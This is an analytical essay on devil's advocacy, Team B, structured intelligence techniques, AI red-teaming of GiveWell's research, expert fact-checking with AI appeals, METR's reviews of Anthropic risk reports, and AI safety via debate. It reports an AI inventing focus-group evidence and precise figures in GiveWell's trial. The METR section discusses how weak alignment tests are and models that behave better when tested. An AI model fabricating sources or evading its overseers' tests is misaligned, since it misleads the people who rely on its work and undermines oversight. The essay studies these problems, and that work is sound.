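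Colby's staff considered appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. The name comes from a Catholic official who had to collect every possible argument against making someone a saint. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had a staff member play the part at a meeting of China analysts. Graham liked the result and asked how to make the role permanent.

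Most of the senior managers the staff interviewed didn't want a permanent devil's advocate. They expected a role-player to drift towards extreme positions because everyone would know it was an act. They also asked what a policymaker should do with both an official estimate and a rebuttal that the agencies didn't believe. They preferred analysts to challenge each other while drafting. The staff noted that managers most liked the options least likely to change anything.

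George Carver, who oversaw the main estimates, objected that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always. A critic who has to disagree with every estimate flags the sound ones along with the faulty ones, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. The disagreement itself therefore doesn't help the reader judge an estimate. The critic's arguments can, but only if the reader can tell good ones from bad. Richard Shryock, who had led several reviews of intelligence failures, thought the advocate should be an outsider who reminded analysts of what they had overlooked, and shouldn't write for policymakers.

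In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or very damaging if wrong. There is no record that he acted on it. The CIA's first permanent unit of this kind came in 2001, when its director ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" two days after the September 11 attacks. Its job was to write deliberately unconventional papers. Israel set up a devil's advocate office after the 1973 war, but Hamas still took the country by surprise in October 2023. That failure is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the office was useless, since nobody knows how many surprises it had helped prevent.

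### Team B

Meanwhile, a board of outside advisers to the president believed that the official estimates understated the Soviet threat, and in 1975 it asked for a competing assessment. Colby resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The government's analysts became Team A, and three groups of outsiders, together called Team B, examined the same data. The groups studying Soviet air defences and missile accuracy attracted little attention. The third, which studied Soviet objectives, became famous, partly because of leaks to the press. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which reviewed the exercise in 1978, counted several leaks during the exercise.

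Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third group, which included Graham, who had since retired from the army. They had about twelve weeks. In their report, Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues admit that this was too short and that the result has flaws. They accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as American leaders would. Americans mostly believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, but Pipes and colleagues argued that Soviet leaders were building forces to fight and win one.

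Some of Team B's predictions were badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the team expected the Soviet Union to produce "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was about 235. The team also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect American submarines without sound, and suggested that it might therefore have deployed one nobody had noticed. It is hard to see what evidence could have changed their minds. The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, wrote after the records became public that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong.

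This seems a little too harsh. In the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, official reviewers who had reexamined military estimates since 1960 called the team's central complaint "close to the mark". But they called its charge that analysts had consistently underestimated Soviet intentions "far too simplistic" and complained that it lacked documentation. Mirror-imaging is a real mistake, and Team B's defenders still credit the team with exposing this and other faults, for example in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). But a critic can be right that an estimate depends on weak reasoning and then replace it with a worse estimate.

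In 1989 the CIA concluded that its own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. On that question, Team A needed a critic who would argue that its estimates were too high, but nobody had picked one. Paul Warnke, an arms-control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, complained that the panel consisted entirely of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". In 2005 a presidential commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons recommended more use of contrarian analysts, but warned against repeating Team B's mistake of always taking a harder line.

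Pipes later defended the exercise in *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, presenting it as part of how American strategists came to abandon the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. That is a claim about influence, which Team B certainly had, but a panel whose members all err in the same direction can also be very persuasive, especially when it has official data and the other side can't reply in the newspapers.

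### Analysis of competing hypotheses

After September 11 and the invasion of Iraq, Congress required US intelligence agencies to make more use of structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for questioning a judgement. One is devil's advocacy. Another is red team analysis, in which analysts try to reason as a rival's leaders would, with the rival's information and fears, and ask what those leaders would do next. (In other fields, including policy research, a red team attacks the work itself.) A third, which agencies still call Team A/Team B, has two groups argue for competing conclusions.

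The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. It has eight steps. Suppose a country has moved tanks to its neighbour's border. The analyst first lists the possible explanations: an exercise, a bluff to win concessions, or an invasion. Second, the analyst lists the evidence. Third, the analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and rates how consistent it is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

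| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved to the border | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| The government has announced an end date for an exercise | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| The government has made no demands | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Most reservists are still at home | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | −2 | −4 | −1 |

In the fourth step, the analyst drops evidence that doesn't help distinguish the explanations, such as the tanks. In the fifth, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings. Invasion has the least evidence against it, so it ranks as most likely. In the sixth, the analyst checks how much this ranking depends on a few items. If the report about the blood is false, the exercise has no evidence against it and moves into first place, so that report needs checking urgently. In the last two steps, the analyst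 reports the conclusion along with the alternatives, and lists future events that would change it, such as a call-up of reservists.

Heuer wanted analysts to look for evidence against their favourite explanation instead of collecting support for it. But the scoring leaves out all the support. Adding up every rating in the last four rows of evidence would have given the exercise a score of 2 and the invasion a score of 1, reversing the ranking.

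The table also omits how common invasions are. Suppose, ignoring bluffs, that 50 of every 1,000 such build-ups end in invasion and the other 950 are exercises. If fresh blood arrives before 80% of invasions but only 2% of exercises, it will arrive in 40 invasions and 19 exercises, so the chance of invasion once it arrives is 40 out of 59, or 68%. If only 10 of every 1,000 build-ups end in invasion, the chance is about 29%. The ACH ratings would be the same in both cases. These calculations use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH will depart from Bayes' theorem in some cases, such as when one explanation is much more likely than the others from the start.

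### Testing ACH on analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, took an ACH course before the experiment and had to use the method. The other half took the course afterwards and could work however they liked.

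The analysts read about a prisoner from an invented region with four tribes, and gave the probability that the prisoner belonged to each one. They knew the size of each tribe and how common twelve characteristics were in it. For example, 10% of the Acanda are under 40, compared with 90% of the Conda. The researchers used Bayes' theorem to calculate the right answers, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. (They treated the characteristics as independent of each other.)

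| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which evidence mattered, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. In the group without ACH, analysts who judged the evidence better also made smaller errors. In the ACH group there was almost no such relationship, perhaps because the scoring rule discards most of what the analyst has worked out. Mandel and colleagues also suggest that ACH can do harm. The first two rows are consistent with this, but with 25 people in each group the differences could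 easily be due to chance.

Both groups did badly. Random answers would have been off by 33 points on average, but an analyst who ignored the evidence and answered 25% four times would have been off by only 13.5, much less than either group.

Supporters of ACH can fairly object that the puzzle supplied every hypothesis and that all the evidence was reliable. Real analysts may fail because they never thought of the right explanation or because somebody deceived them, and ACH might help more with those problems. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. This seems right about combining evidence, but it doesn't answer the objection about missing explanations, which their experiment couldn't test.

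Other studies give little reason to think that ACH makes analysts more accurate. The main exception is Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which drew a sample from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But it also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which undermines the main idea behind ACH. Mandel and colleagues think the studies of ACH were too weak to support a favourable verdict, since many were small or lacked a proper control group, and almost none measured accuracy. More recent reviewers have agreed with Coulthart about devil's advocacy and brainstorming but not about ACH. The six experiments they found on ACH together indicate little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, although parts of the method may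 be useful.

Many analysts don't use the techniques. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at a US agency, and one in three said they never did. In 2016 Artner, Girven and Bruce examined 63 intelligence papers for the RAND Corporation in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, and found signs of a structured technique in 18. They judged that these papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which is unsurprising because many of the 18 used a technique that consists of writing out alternative scenarios. They didn't check whether the papers had turned out to be right.

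### Recalibrating and averaging

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards. Suppose an analyst puts the chances that the prisoner belongs to each of four tribes at 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. The prisoner belongs to exactly one tribe, so these should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. The smallest correction is to take 5 points off each, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This kind of correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

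These figures are less impressive when compared with the 13.5-point error from answering 25% every time. Correcting and averaging pull extreme answers towards the middle, which reduces the error even if the answers are worthless. When the researchers corrected and averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. However, averaging more analysts steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers didn't, and the final error of 9 points is clearly better than 13.5. The analysts as a group therefore had knowledge that most of them couldn't express individually.

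Other forecasts need to move away from the middle. In 2014 Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted. A manager who knows this can adjust later forecasts. One common formula replaces a probability *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *a* is greater than 1 and comes from the analysts' past record. If *a* is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and a forecast of 50% stays the same.

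This kind of recalibration requires a record of past forecasts whose outcomes are known. Such a record is feasible for questions like whether a government will fall this year, but not for what its leader secretly wants. Recalibration also assumes that analysts will keep making the same mistake. If they learn to be more confident and the manager still applies the old correction, the forecasts will become too extreme.

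Mandel and colleagues also cite work by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner on a classified prediction market, where US analysts could see the group's combined forecast and bet against it. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had reached in the usual way on the same questions. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that agencies should combine forecasting methods with structured techniques. Agencies can use both because a manager can average analysts' probabilities however the analysts arrived at them.

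### Assigned and sincere dissent

The laboratory evidence for devil's advocacy is better than the evidence for ACH. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. Many of these experiments used business problems with a calculable best answer, which are quite different from predicting what a foreign leader will do.

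Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing an assigned devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas. This was true even when the others knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view, so the problem isn't only that people argue badly for things they don't believe. Listeners may also find it easier to dismiss an objection when making it is somebody's job. Artner and colleagues mention research in which a devil's advocate even made people more confident in their original view, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side.

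Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In a 2002 study of 201 managers and employees, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that including a member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

On this evidence, an agency should look for a critic who already disagrees with the official view. But everyone on Team B was sincere. Nemeth and colleagues measured how much thinking a dissenter provokes, and a sincere dissenter who is wrong may provoke plenty of thinking and also win the argument. Choosing several people who disagree for different reasons and in different directions would keep most of the advantage of sincerity with less risk of another Team B. It would also cost more, and some estimates have no sincere opponents to recruit. In those cases, which may include the 1973 warning failure,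 an assigned advocate is probably better than none.

### Transparency as a separate aim

Many practitioners think accuracy is the wrong measure of these techniques. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* describes them as tools for thinking, valuable mainly because they make reasoning clearer and easier to defend. A commander who can see the assumptions, the evidence and the rejected alternatives can judge how far to trust an estimate. Reviewers can later find where the estimate went wrong, which gives analysts the feedback they need to improve.

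This is a good argument for writing reasons down, but a weaker one for ACH in particular, because an ACH table may not show how the analyst really reached the conclusion. In Mandel and colleagues' experiment, the analysts who used ACH judged the evidence well and then gave probabilities that hardly reflected it. A commander who read their tables would have trusted those probabilities too much. Artner and colleagues also doubt that senior officials have time to retrace the logic behind several possible outcomes when the analysis gives no clear conclusion.

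Gustafson also suggests that structured analysis may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when the French and German governments didn't. This is possible, but the countries also had different sources, and a single success or failure is hard to interpret.

### AI as devil's advocate

An AI model will argue for any position without embarrassment, which removes one weakness of human devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI challenged the conclusions of groups predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully, and under some conditions they made better decisions. The predictions could be checked, though, and the participants weren't intelligence analysts.

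Nemeth's finding may also apply to an AI devil's advocate, since everyone knows it is playing a part. The AI could instead help people who really disagree. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies this in groups where the dissenter has less power than the majority. A junior analyst who disagrees with a department head is in that position.

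AI could also make dissent rarer. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) worries that generative AI will draw analysts towards mainstream views. The evidence from peer review gives this some support, because AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms much more often than human reviewers did. If every analyst asks the same model for objections, they will probably all get the same ones and miss whatever the model misses.

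*GroundWork* (2026) presents an AI tool for comparing rival estimates. An analyst can write two competing judgements about the next five years, and the tool checks both against a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it with worked examples and expert feedback. These can show whether analysts would find the tool useful, but it will take at least five years to find out whether it makes such judgements more accurate.

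## Policy analysis: red-teaming charity research and an AI risk report

A charity that pays for bed nets never finds out exactly how many lives the nets saved, because it can't count the deaths that would have happened without them. Policy analysts have to estimate such figures from surveys, trials in other places and a good deal of judgement.

### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the health programmes it thinks do the most good per dollar. Its researchers sometimes red-team their own conclusions, but they don't have time to do this for everything GiveWell funds. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial from May to September 2025 in which AI models did some of the red-teaming.

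First, an AI model wrote a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature on a programme. A model then read this summary along with GiveWell's own report and some internal documents. GiveWell told it to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, drop any that the report already dealt with, estimate how much each of the others would change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. To get less obvious criticisms, GiveWell included questions such as why people in the target community would say the programme won't work. GiveWell's researchers then read the results and picked the criticisms worth pursuing. Each programme took about 75 minutes of staff time, including an hour spent reading the criticisms.

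| Programme | Criticisms | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | no total given | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the criticisms were useful, which fits the table. Leaving out seasonal malaria medicine, the researchers wanted to look into 14 of roughly 85 criticisms. Only 6 of the 14, or 7% of all the criticisms, were new to them. They already knew about the other 8 problems but had not mentioned them in the documents they gave the AI, which shows that the AI could find real problems without a hint. By December 2025 GiveWell had the impression that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%, but it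 had not tested those models systematically.

One of the best criticisms concerned GiveWell's estimate of the benefit of treating malnourished children, which compared their weight when they entered a programme with their weight when they left. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, the time of day and weighing errors, and children tend to enter a programme when they are at their worst. Suppose a girl usually weighs 7 kilograms but weighs 6.8 on the day she is admitted. Even if the treatment does nothing, she will probably weigh about 7 next time, and the records will show a gain of 200 grams. GiveWell agreed that this effect, known as regression to the mean, probably inflates its estimate. Its model also leaves out some benefits of treatment, such as antibiotics and medical referrals, so the net error could be smaller.

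Other criticisms were false alarms. The AI often criticized data or methods that GiveWell doesn't use, and it made up precise estimates, such as a 15–25% drop in cost-effectiveness. It also invented evidence. When it warned that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, it cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. It could not give a source when asked, and GiveWell's researchers found no trace of the groups. They still plan to investigate the warning because it is plausible without the invented evidence.

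AI red-teaming helped GiveWell most on topics where it had reviewed the least literature. For syphilis, the AI's literature summary included studies the researchers hadn't seen, though their own later search found others it had missed. One criticism was that women treated during pregnancy may catch syphilis again from untreated partners. For a 2022 grant, GiveWell had estimated that 32% of treated women would be reinfected before their next birth. But in a study in Kampala, only 18.3% of the partners of women who tested positive received treatment, and GiveWell now thinks it may have underestimated the problem.

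The AI rarely raised anything unfamiliar about bed nets, which are among the programmes GiveWell has studied most. One exception was its suggestion that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to nets. GiveWell concluded that the exercise was worth the time for subjects like syphilis but not for bed nets. It has not compared the results with what a researcher could find by reading the literature for the same 75 minutes, which would be a fairer test of whether the AI saves time.

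An hour for 15 criticisms allows only four minutes each, and many of the people judging them belonged to the teams whose work was being criticized. They were the best people to spot a misunderstanding, but they may have dismissed some sound objections. "Worth investigating" is a lower standard than "correct". GiveWell doesn't expect the exercise to cause major changes in its grants.

### A six-stage alternative

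GiveWell invited outsiders to do better, and one of them blamed the workflow. According to the forum post *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, GiveWell had gone wrong by giving one model all the material at once and asking for everything in a single pass. Its author built a system that splits the work among AI agents in six stages:

1. One agent divides the research into separate questions.
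2. Other agents investigate one question each, with a note on what GiveWell's analysis already takes into account.
3. A verifier checks every citation and factual claim.
4. Another agent changes the relevant numbers in GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much the result moves.
5. A pair of agents challenges the criticisms that remain.
6. A final agent writes up the survivors.

The author tried this on water chlorination for about $30. Of 31 criticisms, 30 passed the verifier and 28 survived the challenge, so the post reports that 90% were useful, compared with GiveWell's 15 to 30%. These figures aren't comparable because GiveWell's researchers judged their AI's criticisms, while other AI agents judged the new system's, and nobody independent has checked the results. The author admits that the filters may be too lenient. The post describes seven of the findings as new and of critical or moderate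 importance. That is 23% of the total, which is within GiveWell's range, but no outsider made that classification either.

The choice of model may also explain some of the difference, because the new system used Claude while GiveWell had mostly preferred ChatGPT. The author denies this but didn't run the same workflow with both. The agents also had GiveWell's published AI-generated criticisms to work from. One of the four "critical" findings, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine, was already in GiveWell's AI output, though without a verified source. The claim that the system invented no sources is easier to believe, because AI agents can check citations fairly well and the author has published the output for others to examine.

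GiveWell's reply to the post gives the diagnosis some support. GiveWell had originally suspected that a more complex workflow would bring only marginal gains. It said it had since built a system of several agents, most of them acting as different kinds of critic, and that this worked better than the original, though it gave no figures.

### The errors everyone missed

Neither trial measured a detection rate. If the researchers, the AI and the outside critic all overlooked a mistake in the chlorination analysis, it doesn't appear in anyone's count. GiveWell could plant errors in a report and see how many the AI finds, as the BMJ did with its reviewers.

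An easier method would use the overlap between two reviews. While GiveWell was testing AI on its seasonal malaria research, a human team spent several weeks red-teaming the same programme, and the AI raised some of the same concerns. Suppose the people had found 20 problems and the AI 10, with 5 in common. The AI would then have found a quarter of the problems the people found. If it also found a quarter of all the problems, there would be 40 in total, and both reviews would have missed 15 of them. The true number would probably be higher, because some problems are harder for everyone to see. GiveWell has not published the counts needed for this calculation.

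### Checking the facts in a research report

Huang and colleagues could count shared mistakes because they already knew whether some of the claims their specialists checked were correct. The specialists scored 60.8% on those claims, which is hard to blame on ignorance or carelessness. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the field. The specialists proposed the research questions themselves and chose, from six AI-written reports, the three they felt most confident about. They also knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

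The researchers created false claims by altering real sentences from the reports. Some altered sentences cited a source that didn't exist or didn't support the claim. Others reversed cause and effect, or dropped a qualification so that a narrow finding became a general one. The true claims were narrow statements, such as a particular statistic, that the researchers had checked against the cited source.

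Normally, researchers collect experts' answers once and mark every AI system against them. Huang and colleagues let AI systems appeal against the answer key by submitting evidence and reasoning. An expert compared each appeal with the reasoning behind the existing answer and changed the key if the system's case was better. The researchers scored the system only after this review. Over three rounds of appeals, each by a stronger system, the key's accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the difference between the experts' tasks. An expert who starts from nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an expert reviewing an appeal only has to compare two finished cases.

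The published percentages for the first round of appeals correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Expert's first answer | AI's answer | Claims | Expert right after the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 32 of the 40 good corrections and were misled in 4 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. The experts and the AI together got 115 of the 143 claims right, compared with 87 for the experts alone and 104 for the AI alone. This is good evidence that the experts were weighing the arguments rather than deferring to the AI.

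But the appeals corrected none of the 16 claims that both the expert and the AI had got wrong. An appeal only happens when the AI disagrees with the key, so nobody rechecks a mistake they share. Without hidden answers, these claims would probably have seemed among the safest in the reports, since the two had checked them separately and agreed. Stronger AI systems caught some of the remaining errors in later rounds, but 13 of the 143 answers were still wrong at the end.

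A revisable key also creates a conflict of interest. The researchers' own fact-checking system, DeepFact-Eval, made the appeals in the last two rounds. It then scored 83.4% against the finished key, compared with 69.1% for its best competitor. Some of that lead may come from revisions based on DeepFact-Eval's arguments, because most of its competitors had no chance to appeal. The researchers recognise that a key can become biased towards the systems that revise it, and plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the answers.

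The same problem affects their test on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of SciFact's answers, and the accuracy estimate rose to 94.7% after the researchers re-examined the disagreements. Some of the old answers may well have been wrong, but re-examining only the disagreements can raise a score and never lower it, because cases where the system agreed with a mistaken answer still count as correct.

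The project took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims. On the claims used for testing, the first round took about two-thirds of the experts' time, and the number needing attention fell from 621 to 182 by the last round. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. The researchers chose important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower, but it is high enough that nobody should rely on such a report without checking it.

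### METR's review of an argument about risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publishes its case that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous report rated this risk "very low".

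Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight claims. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably stop misalignment from causing a catastrophe if Anthropic knows about it or if it appears only in certain situations. These claims partly back each other up, since a misaligned model that can't do much harm is still fairly safe. Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, but no test can settle whether it has.

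METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

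Finally, how much a clean test result lowers the estimated risk depends on the tests' detection rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and tests find nothing. If the tests would catch 90% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would catch only 30%, it falls to about 7%. A clean result therefore means little unless Anthropic can show that its tests would have found the problem. Showing this is especially difficult if the model can tell when someone is testing it and behaves better as a result.

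Relying on limited abilities also means that a stronger model could undermine METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, even if nothing else changed. Evidence that Anthropic's training reliably produces well-behaved models would be more likely to apply to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as "relatively lightweight". They could look for gaps in the reasoning but could not check whether the underlying data were as Anthropic described them. The internal version was still more informative than the public one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

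### METR's other reviews

METR had been able to ask more questions in some earlier reviews. For its review of Anthropic's first such report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) saw unredacted drafts and got further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents as a result, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. For a March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment tests were, the same weakness it emphasised in October.

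In May, METR separated its opinion of the conclusion even more clearly from its opinion of the argument. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey about how people used the model, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its wording and answer options were poor, and that earlier research had found that answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

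The miscounted answer is the only one of these faults that someone could confirm without much judgement, and it is a small one. Reasonable people could disagree about how large a survey has to be or how much weight to give it. METR's criticisms on those points are valuable because METR gives reasons that readers can assess.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw the private version of the August report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

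*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate but hid how close it was to 2, and a reviewer with only the public report could not have noticed this.

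Greater access didn't give the public more to check. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alongside this review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from that assessment, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to redact anything or veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

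METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in October 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026. It may have been right every time, but we can't tell from its record how well it would recognise a dangerous model. Even if the true risk had been 5% instead of 0.5%, probably nothing would have happened. We also don't know how many errors METR overlooked in the reports, because nobody has planted any for it to find.

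There are also doubts about METR's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff for this role and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic, but they don't rule out a milder bias. A better test would be to repeat part of the review with a team that has the same access but no such ties.

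## Debate and critique before a less expert judge

METR's staff know enough about AI to follow an argument about its risks, but often the person judging a piece of work knows much less than whoever produced it. A patient may have to choose between two treatments, or a manager may have to decide whether to trust an AI model's analysis in an unfamiliar field. Courts handle this problem by having lawyers argue both sides in front of a jury of laypeople.

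### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Two AI models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The game is meant mainly for training, and a trained model can answer without a debate.

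Suppose the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of the passport or the express service, but can easily decide whether two weeks is soon enough. Alice can't switch to Hawaii now, because she would be admitting that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

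The debaters follow one line of argument and leave out everything else that matters about holidays. If both always pick their best reply, the line they follow is evidence about all the lines they skipped. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't evaluate a professional's move, but can watch two professionals play to the end and count the points.

This can save the judge a lot of work. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half, and her counts must add up to seven, so she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob says the second count is wrong. Alice splits it into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second group again. She then has to claim one prime in 13 and 14 and another in 15 and 16. Bob picks the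 last pair, Alice says that 15 is prime, and the judge checks by dividing it by 3. For numbers up to a billion, this would take about 30 rounds, but the judge would still only have to test one number and do some addition.

Irving and colleagues also give a general version. Let *H* be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question *q*. If each side makes one statement, Alice wins when she can find a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*:

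∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

With the help of perfect debaters, a judge who alone could answer only questions that are quick to solve can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, provided that harder questions may have longer debates. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly only after an astronomically long time.

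The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge whose check never fails. With real ones, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting has to be settled by experiment. In their own very simple experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas debaters who use words can also make up evidence.

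### Mistakes that neither side can find

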